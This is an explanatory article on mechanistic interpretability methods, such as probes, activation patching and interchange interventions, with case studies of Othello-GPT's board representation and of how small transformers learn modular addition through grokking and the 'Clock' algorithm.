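# Documented cases where trained networks used algorithms researchers did not anticipate

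## What does it mean to say which algorithm a trained network uses?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside neural networks and aims to describe them as algorithms a person can follow. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. No one writes down a method for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers therefore have to look for the network's method after training.

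*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) draws on interpretability researcher Chris Olah's comparison between interpreting a trained network and reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The program's machine instructions can all be read, but the variable names and comments that would explain them are gone, and a network never had any.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a model, since they can inspect all its weights and repeat all its calculations. But they lack a description at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, which lies between the record of inputs and outputs and the low-level detail. In this sense, an algorithm of a network is a step-by-step description, in terms of variables and operations, that matches what the network's internal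 states do and cause.

### A network small enough to check

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of an algorithm that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and returns 1 if the two checks agree. It returns 1 for 0,0,1,1, where both pairs match, and for 0,1,1,0, where neither does. It returns 0 for 0,0,1,0, where only the first pair matches.

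In the small network that carries this out, one unit computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first. Each outputs 0 instead of a negative result. Both units are 0 when the inputs match, and one of them is 1 when they differ. No single unit therefore represents "the first pair matches"; that variable corresponds to whether the two units are equal.

Such a correspondence does not yet show that the network runs the algorithm. Philosophers have long worried that, if the mapping between physical states and program states is loose enough, almost any object would count as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues defend a causal test, which checks whether the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output when its internal values are changed. For example, the inputs 0,0,1,1 and 0,1,1,0 both normally give 1. If the network is run on 0,0,1,1 but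 the two first-pair units are overwritten with their values from 0,1,1,0, the algorithm has a failed first check and a successful second one. It therefore predicts 0, and the network has to output 0 as well. The algorithm fits the network if predictions like this hold for every such swap. Agreement on ordinary inputs is a much weaker condition, because many different algorithms compute the same function.

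A different algorithm for the same task checks the first pair and then computes the final answer from all four inputs at once, without checking the last pair separately. Geiger and colleagues show that a one-to-one translation of variables turns this algorithm into the original one, because the first check and the final answer together determine the missing check. Which algorithm a network runs can therefore depend on which quantities count as its variables, and some disputes about whether two networks compute differently are about that choice.

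### Inside a transformer

Interpretability researchers most often analyze transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, numbers or moves in a board game, and converts each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running total is called the residual stream.

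A standard layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and copies over a mixture of what their vectors contain. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons activates for certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

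Apart from a rescaling step, the parts communicate only by addition. The vector after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ),

where h_0 is the vector for the token itself. Researchers can therefore split the stream into contributions and ask what each one does. They often look for directions in the stream in preference to single neurons, because one neuron frequently responds to several unrelated concepts.

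Barez and colleagues describe a small mechanism that shows how a network's components work together. Suppose the sequence so far is A B C A B, and the network should continue it with C. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, compares the current token B with this copied information, gives most weight to the position of C, and raises the logit of C. The two heads form a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task.

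### Reading a network's states

The simplest way to search for a variable is with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. To test whether a language model represents grammatical category, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the residual stream at each word, labels the words as nouns, verbs and so on, and fits the probe to predict the labels. If the probe correctly labels new words, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

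*Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses this same example to show that a probe's accuracy may come from the model's representation of which word it is, with no separate representation of grammatical category. A common control trains a second probe on the same inputs with random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the original result reflects the probe's capacity. More flexible, non-linear probes make the problem worse because they can compute a quantity that the network never computes. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, researchers have tended to think that linear probes reveal features the network uses and that complex ones may not. A linear probe avoids one source of error, but it can still read out something that no later layer uses, such as information left over from earlier processing. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that a quantity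 is absent, because the quantity may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

Unlike probing, principal component analysis doesn't require a guess about what to look for. It takes a large set of activation vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the vectors along the leading directions can reveal a shape, such as a ring with the seven weekdays in calendar order. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for such rings among the top five components of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. However, the method ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance can determine the output. A ring in the activations also doesn't show that the network computes anything by moving around it.

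Researchers can test for periodic structure with the Fourier transform. A Fourier feature represents a number n by the pair sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), which places n on a circle that repeats every T steps. With T = 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share one point, so the feature carries the last digit; with T = 2 it separates odd from even. To test a neuron, a researcher records its activation for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, then applies the Fourier transform, which rewrites the list of values as a sum of sine and cosine waves. Any finite list can be written this way, but if two or three periods account for almost the whole signal, the neuron's response is periodic. Feucht and colleagues ran a variant of the test with probes, fitting one to the sine and one to the cosine of a sum for every period from 1 to 150. Like the other tests, the Fourier test can find a pattern but doesn't show what the rest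 of the network does with it.

### Changing a network's states

To learn whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it, researchers have to change something inside the network and observe the effect. The crudest method is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average value. In small networks made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads makes the networks worse at continuing repeated sequences, which shows that the heads contribute to this ability. When an ablation has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because another component may do the same job or take over once the first is gone.

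Activation patching is a gentler method that replaces an internal activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. Suppose a language model completes "4 + 3 =" with 7. A researcher also runs it on "4 + 5 =", copies the output of one attention head from that run into the run on "4 + 3 =", and measures the change in a score such as the logit of 9 minus the logit of 7. If the score rises, the head carries information that distinguishes the two problems. The experiment does not show what this information is, and it may be the second number or the already computed sum.

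A better choice of inputs separates the two. The other problem could be "1 + 5 =", whose numbers both differ from those in "4 + 3 =". If the patched activation holds the second number, the model should now compute 4 + 5 and answer 9. If it holds the first number, the model should answer 4, from 1 + 3, and if it holds the finished sum, 6. This test is called an interchange intervention. It patches only the part of an activation said to hold one variable and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Some researchers use "patching" and "interchange intervention" to mean the same thing, but patching without such a prediction only locates information and doesn't test an algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

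The part that holds a variable is rarely a tidy set of neurons. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning which part to swap. Feucht and colleagues used it to find where Llama keeps the month in questions such as "what month is two months after April?" Their procedure trains a matrix R whose columns pick out a few directions in the residual stream, and then replaces the original vector h_o with

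h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where h_c comes from another question, for example "six months after October". The formula swaps the vector's content along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. If those directions hold the starting month, Llama should answer December, two months after October. Training adjusts R until as many swaps as possible come out as predicted, and the researchers then score it on pairs that played no part in the training.

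A search for the map that best matches a network's activations to an algorithm's variables needs limits on which maps it can consider. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. This result makes an old worry among philosophers precise. The proof does not apply if the search is restricted to linear directions, but that restriction is itself an assumption about how networks encode information. *PLOT* (2026) adds that high interchange accuracy supports a proposed match on the pairs researchers tested but does not establish an exact match.

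Interventions also rarely account for all of a behaviour. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when all activations outside it are replaced with those from a different input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The rest may be noise or a second mechanism that nobody has described.

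### What counts as unanticipated

In the strict sense, a network's algorithm is unanticipated when a later finding contradicts a hypothesis about it that researchers had published or that earlier work had plainly implied. Surprise alone is a poor criterion because almost anything inside a network can surprise somebody. The strict sense excludes odd mechanisms that nobody had made a guess about, as well as cases where people attributed a guess to the field only after they knew the answer.

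The months question meets the standard because both the expectation and the contradiction are on record. Earlier studies had found that small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around as hours do at 12, represent numbers periodically, and that language models arrange months in a circle. Feucht and colleagues call it a natural hypothesis that a language model would count months by similar wrap-around arithmetic, then report that Llama does not. Sometimes the expectation is itself a recent discovery. For example, the Clock, an algorithm that adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle, became the standard account of modular addition in small transformers before researchers proposed a rival.

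Hypotheses about a network's algorithm go wrong in three ways. Researchers may have the wrong variable. For example, they looked for black and white discs inside Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, but the network distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's. Researchers may also have the wrong procedure, when the network represents the quantities they expected but combines them by different steps, as with Llama's handling of months. Or they may assume one procedure where there are several, either within a single network or across networks trained on the same task. The universality hypothesis, which claims that networks trained on similar data arrive at similar internal solutions, makes this last mistake easy because it encourages researchers to generalise from the first network they study.

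A wrong variable and a wrong procedure can be hard to distinguish, because a change of variables may turn one procedure into another, as it did in the four-input example. Different evidence reveals each error, however. A wrong variable tends to show up when a probe for some other quantity works much better. Probes for the inputs and the answer can all succeed even when the proposed procedure is wrong, so only an intervention on the steps between them can reveal that error. Several procedures at once are the hardest to detect, because an average hides them. An interchange accuracy of 70 per cent could mean that the proposed algorithm is roughly right on every input, or that it is exactly right on 70 per cent of inputs and the network uses something else on the rest.

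## Does Othello-GPT track black and white discs, or its own and its opponent's?

In the board game Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, along a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes. One move can change discs on the far side of the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

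Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on such lists. They wanted to know whether a network that learns to continue sequences only memorises statistical regularities or also represents the process behind them. Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each of its 60 tokens stands for one of the squares that are free at the start. The training data contained no rules, no picture of the board and no indication that C4 lies next to B4. The network was trained only to predict the next move and got no reward for winning.

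The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had collected about 140,000. On new games, the random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a network without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Later researchers have mostly studied the random-game version, and "Othello-GPT" without qualification refers to that one.

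### Probes for black and white

To find out whether Othello-GPT represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20 per cent at every layer, only slightly better than the 27 to 29 per cent they had on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, were wrong on only 1.7 per cent of squares after the seventh layer, against 26.2 per cent on the untrained network. If these more flexible probes had worked out the board from the moves by themselves, they should have succeeded on the untrained network too.

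The researchers then edited the network's representation of a partial game. They chose one square and used gradient descent to adjust the activations at the last position until the probe classified that square differently. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then took the network's N highest-scoring moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

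Across 1,000 positions that can arise in play, Othello-GPT averaged 0.12 errors when Li and colleagues changed its activations, compared with 2.68 when they left them alone. Across 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the changes reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The training data contained no such boards, so memorised associations between boards and moves can hardly explain the result. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way."

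### A neuron that alternated between colours

The second part of that conclusion troubled the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Each part of a transformer reads the residual stream through a matrix multiplication, which easily extracts information that lies along a fixed direction. A variable that the network used but no linear probe could find would have undermined many of the field's methods. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023) describes how Nanda spent a weekend looking for simpler underlying features.

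He noticed that some neurons fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to fire on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so both conditions come to the same thing: the opponent holds D1 and the player to move holds E2. If C0, the next square on that diagonal, is empty, the player can legally move there. (Nanda numbered the columns from 0.)

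He then trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Each was nearly perfect on its own positions. The direction that meant "black" in one probe meant "white" in the other, and swapping the labels let either probe work fairly well on the other player's turns.

The algebra for a single occupied square shows why the original linear probes failed. Let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. From the point of view of the player to move, the disc's owner is

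m = c × t,

where +1 means "mine" and −1 means "the opponent's". Since t × t = 1, it follows that c = m × t. In words, a disc's colour is its owner multiplied by whose turn it is.

| Player to move (t) | Disc colour (c) | Owner (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Black (+1) | Mine (+1) |
| Black (+1) | White (−1) | Opponent's (−1) |
| White (−1) | Black (+1) | Opponent's (−1) |
| White (−1) | White (−1) | Mine (+1) |

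Suppose the residual stream holds m along one direction and t along another. A linear probe for colour can only form a weighted sum,

s = a·m + b·t + k,

which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two rows with black discs require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives 2k > 0. The two rows with white discs require −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, which add up to 2k < 0. No weights can satisfy both.

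The contradiction disappears if the probe is trained only on one player's turns. With black to move, t is always +1, so c = m. With white to move, c = −m, so the same direction works with its sign reversed. If the probe is trained on both players' turns, the two halves of its data require opposite signs.

A non-linear probe can avoid this problem by multiplying m and t itself. For these values c = |m + t| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probe did something like this, combining whose turn it was with who owned the disc. The comparison with an untrained network could not have revealed this, because an untrained network gave the probe no reliable m to use. The guess would also explain why the edits worked even though the labels were wrong. If a probe computes m × t, an edit that changes m to switch the probe's answer from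 black to white pushes the activations along the ownership direction, one way on black's turns and the other way on white's.

Nanda reports that, before the outcome was known, Chris Olah predicted that the non-linear probe was picking up a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected a truly non-linear one. These predictions and the published conclusion make Othello-GPT an unusually well-recorded case of researchers probing for the wrong variable.

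### Testing the new labels

Nanda, Andrew Lee and Wattenberg then tested this systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), training linear probes to label each square as mine, yours or empty. Accuracy rose from 90.9 per cent in the first layer to 99 per cent by the middle of the network, and peaked at 99.6. Linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded 75 per cent, and non-linear probes for the same labels peaked at 98.7. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, obtained almost the same figures for mine, yours and empty, from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent.

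The old linear probes' accuracy of 75 per cent may not show that they had found part of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how well simple inputs already predict the same quantity. Nanda and colleagues report that always guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8 per cent of the time. A linear probe can also tell occupied squares from empty ones without knowing any colours, since, as Li and colleagues note, occupancy is a linear function of the moves played. The algebra only prevents a linear probe from taking the further step of working out a disc's colour from its owner and the turn.

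Nanda and colleagues also edited the board, with a much simpler method than gradient descent. To turn an opponent's disc on a given square into one of the player's own, they added a fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + αp,

where p is the probe's "mine" direction for that square and α sets the size of the push. On 1,000 test positions this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also recreated the linear probes and reported near-perfect edits with their directions.

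Both kinds of edit work, so their success doesn't settle which labels are right. The better evidence for ownership is that one fixed direction per square works on both players' turns, whereas a "black" direction would have to reverse after every move. The neurons and attention heads that read or write the board also distinguish discs by owner. Still, colour and owner carry the same information once the turn is known, and Nanda and colleagues say their results add to the earlier paper rather than contradict it. They describe the mistake of labelling discs by colour as "projecting our preconceptions", since colour is the natural label for someone looking at a board.

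In Nanda's first trials, moves that an edit made legal often received less probability than moves that were already legal, and the size of the edit had to be adjusted from case to case. In the later, systematic experiments, the edit had to be applied at several layers to work, possibly because the residual stream still contains older information about the board that later layers can use.

### Computing the board without replaying the game

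Othello-GPT can't keep a board in memory and update it after each move, as a programmer probably would, because a transformer processes all positions in a sequence in parallel. When a layer works on move 30, it can use what earlier layers computed for move 29, but not the output of the same layer or any later one. If the board after move 29 is complete only at layer 5, layers 1 to 5 can't use it to compute the board after move 30. Updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers for a whole game, and the network has eight.

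Once someone plays on a square, it stays occupied, so the network can track empty squares just by collecting the moves made so far. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this. They compared the vector these heads write for each move with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 is exactly opposite). A probe for empty squares scored 76.8 per cent before the first attention step and 98.9 per cent after it.

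Working out which player owns a disc takes more computation, and the behaviour of the attention heads suggests how the model does it. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. These heads switch between odd and even moves at each new position, so they can separate the two players' moves without representing either colour.

The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for this feature reached an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 97 per cent. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for the square of one flipped disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if the disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The feature surprised Nanda and colleagues because a program would need a list of flipped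 discs to update the board one move at a time, which a transformer cannot do over a whole game. They left open how the rest of the network uses the feature.

If Othello-GPT works out the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the first at which the network's top-ranked moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. This still happened when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

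They suggest that the network has more than one circuit for choosing moves. Near the end of the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so simple cues about a square's surroundings may be enough to choose one. The full board still matters, since editing the network's representation of it in positions after move 30 left 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without the edits. The timing evidence is also indirect, because a probe's failure at an early layer is only weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

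### A bag of heuristics

The ownership probes show what Othello-GPT represents but not how it computes that representation. Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager investigated this in a 2024 forum report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, and found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board.

Their main example is neuron 421 in layer 1 (they count layers from 0). It fires if a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 already have discs, and it then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess because someone who plays A4 has often trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, and all of these belong to the opponent now that the turn has passed to the other player. But the move may have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 or C4 can still belong to the player whose turn it now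 is. The neuron fires anyway, and later layers correct the mistake. A neuron in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is empty.

The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The researchers also saw the network's estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network reaches its answer by adding up many unreliable rules.

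The rules are more exact for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as an empty square followed by an opponent's disc and then one's own. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns, all favouring the same move, with an F1 score above 0.99. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that met this threshold covered 75 per cent of all patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 increased coverage to 91 per cent. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which may help because corners and edges are rarely legal moves early in the game.

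When the researchers switched off a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6, the probability of its move fell by only 1.5 per cent on average. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent, so those neurons normally make their moves less likely. Lin and colleagues think they do so because the network learned from random games, in which every legal move is equally likely, and has to even out its predictions. Their best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm alongside it. Researchers have since described similar neurons in language models that do arithmetic.

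Karvonen and Rager tested the idea on a larger scale with Singh, Wen and another colleague in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

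A narrower experiment gave more mixed results. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and removed the neurons that detect one of them. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 in positions where only that pattern was present, and by 0.031 where only the other was present. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, removing the neurons cut the move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the relevant positions, ten times as often as in the control positions. The rules therefore affect the moves they describe, but the network can usually still predict the move without these neurons. Singh and colleagues infer that it has other mechanisms, and cite Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not follow local rules.

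Some readers of the 2024 report questioned whether a bag of heuristics is the opposite of an algorithm. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, written as a few nested loops, also runs a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine did all the checks at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. On this view, the question is whether a short description could generate all the rules. Another commenter thought that adding up local rules might be close to the best a network with this architecture can do.

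The reply is more convincing for legal moves than for the board. The 1,036 patterns all follow from one rule of Othello, and the neurons that detect most of them may well apply that rule square by square. Neuron 421, however, follows a rule that is sometimes false and does not follow from the rules of the game. Nobody has produced a compact description of how Othello-GPT computes the board, which would have to account for such errors and their corrections.

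The representation may be more orderly than the rules that build it. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg point out in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) that 64 separate probes do not distinguish between a square and its contents. They find that the probes' directions share structure, which suggests that the network stores the states of different squares in related ways.

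### Is it a world model?

Othello-GPT became a standard example in the debate over whether language models can have world models, internal representations of the process that generates their data. Two philosophical papers use it as evidence that they can. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says the evidence for an internal board is striking, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the network as having learned a hidden model of the rules and the board.

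Nanda takes the experiments as strong evidence that training on next-token prediction can produce a world model, but doubts that they show how often this happens in large language models. In Othello, a single compact state determines which moves are legal. Storing it takes about 128 of the network's 512 dimensions. Using that much capacity may not be worthwhile in a model of ordinary text if shortcuts that use fewer dimensions work nearly as well.

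Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, objected to relying on probes, which can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how information is arranged across the network. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama 2. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, and to more than 20 per cent for models trained on championship games.

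Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' internal states by finding a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After this mapping, the activations of paired models trained on random games had cosine similarities between 0.74 and 0.93 (1 would mean identical directions). In two of the best models, the square whose vector was closest to the predicted move's vector was next to that move on the board. Yuan and Søgaard regard these results as stronger evidence for a world model than the probes provided.

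That claim goes too far, because models trained on the same games could resemble one another by sharing statistics about moves, whether or not they represent a board. The models in the alignment test had also seen only 20,000 games each, and at that stage their top prediction on random games was illegal between 27 and 38 per cent of the time. Models can therefore be highly similar and still represent the position poorly. The study also did not edit any internal board, so its evidence complements the earlier interventions but cannot replace them.

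A more serious criticism concerns the version trained on championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises experiments by Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a network treats two move sequences as equivalent when they lead to the same board. The championship version failed, predicting a move after one sequence but rejecting it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

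This difference fits the original probe results. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes misread at least 9.4 per cent of squares in the championship version, compared with 1.7 per cent in the version trained on random play. The championship version was trained on far fewer games. Expert players also reach only a small share of the positions the rules allow, so a network can often predict their moves without tracking every disc, which is harder to do with random play.

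Even the version trained on random games represents the game imperfectly. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it assigns to illegal moves and found that the total rises during a game, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58. Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01 per cent does not reveal this, because it counts only the top prediction. The rise comes late in the game, when Nanda and colleagues' board probes also lose accuracy and the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the board. Nobody has yet established whether the network computes the late board poorly because simpler cues are enough to find legal moves, or relies on those cues because the late board is hard to compute.

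## How do small transformers add numbers that wrap around?

Modular addition is a simpler task than Othello, and researchers have proposed two compact descriptions of how small transformers do it. The sum (a + b) mod n is the remainder when a + b is divided by n, so (7 + 8) mod 12 = 3. Each of the n numbers is a separate token, and nothing in the network's input indicates that 8 comes after 7 or that either is a quantity. The network trains on part of the n × n table of sums and then has to predict the rest.

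### Grokking

Researchers became interested in such tasks because of a strange pattern in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for addition, division and other operations, and kept part of each table for testing. On division mod 97, with half the table used for training, the network answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million steps to reach the same accuracy. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking.

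A network that has memorised its examples has almost no errors left to learn from, so it was unclear why it would improve further. On one task, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other adjustments. The researchers also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle.

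Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what changes inside a network when it groks. They used n = 113 and a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The neurons were ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data. In a review of his original write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says he chose the problem semi-accidentally and that using a small model on a clean task made the analysis unusually easy.

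### The Clock

Tom Lieberum, a co-author, found periodic patterns inside the network early in the project. To examine them, the researchers took the Fourier transform of the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers. Of the 56 possible frequencies for n = 113, only six had a substantial share of the signal. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the point on a circle at angle 2πka/n, so counting from 0 to n goes round the circle k times. The attention weights, neuron activations and logits were also periodic.

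From this, Nanda and colleagues inferred an algorithm they called Fourier multiplication, which later researchers call the Clock. It adds two numbers by adding their angles. For 7 + 8 with n = 12 and k = 1, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum is 450°, a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is the position of 3.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so it needs the angle-addition identities. With w = 2πk/n, these are

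cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

To score a candidate answer c, the network rotates the result back by c's angle:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this last step is only a weighted sum, which the output weights can compute. Adding the angles is harder because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

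A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours on the circle. With n = 113 and k = 14, the answer that is 8 too high lies only 3.2° from the right one and scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer lies 172° away and scores −0.99. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies,

logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where α_k is the weight of frequency k. Only the right answer gets the highest score from every one of them.

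### Evidence for the Clock

If the network computes its logits this way, the matrix of weights from its neurons to its logits should need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from ten such directions with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. The corresponding function, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the neurons' combined activity along each direction. For example, the activity along the cosine direction for frequency 14 was about 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is nearly a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). The complete formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits.

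For the ablations, the researchers wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b and set some of the waves to zero. Removing any of the five key frequencies substantially increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing any other frequency did not increase it, and removing everything except the key frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. In a similar test on the neurons, keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, whereas removing them made the network worse than random guessing. The waves that the Clock predicts are therefore necessary, and the network's other computations make its answers slightly worse.

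The evidence for how the network multiplies is weaker. The researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas containing products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent. Most neurons therefore behave approximately as if they contained the required products. But a ReLU neuron can't multiply two inputs directly, and the paper does not explain how the layer produces the right combination. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports products of this kind in the MLP of an image generator that receives pictures representing a and b and produces the picture for their sum.

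Nanda and colleagues used the formula to trace how the algorithm developed during training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, deleting the key frequencies increasingly harmed its answers on the training examples, so it was coming to rely on the Clock while its test loss stayed flat. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the memorised solution, which requires larger weights. The algorithm behind grokking therefore forms gradually and is largely complete before test accuracy jumps.

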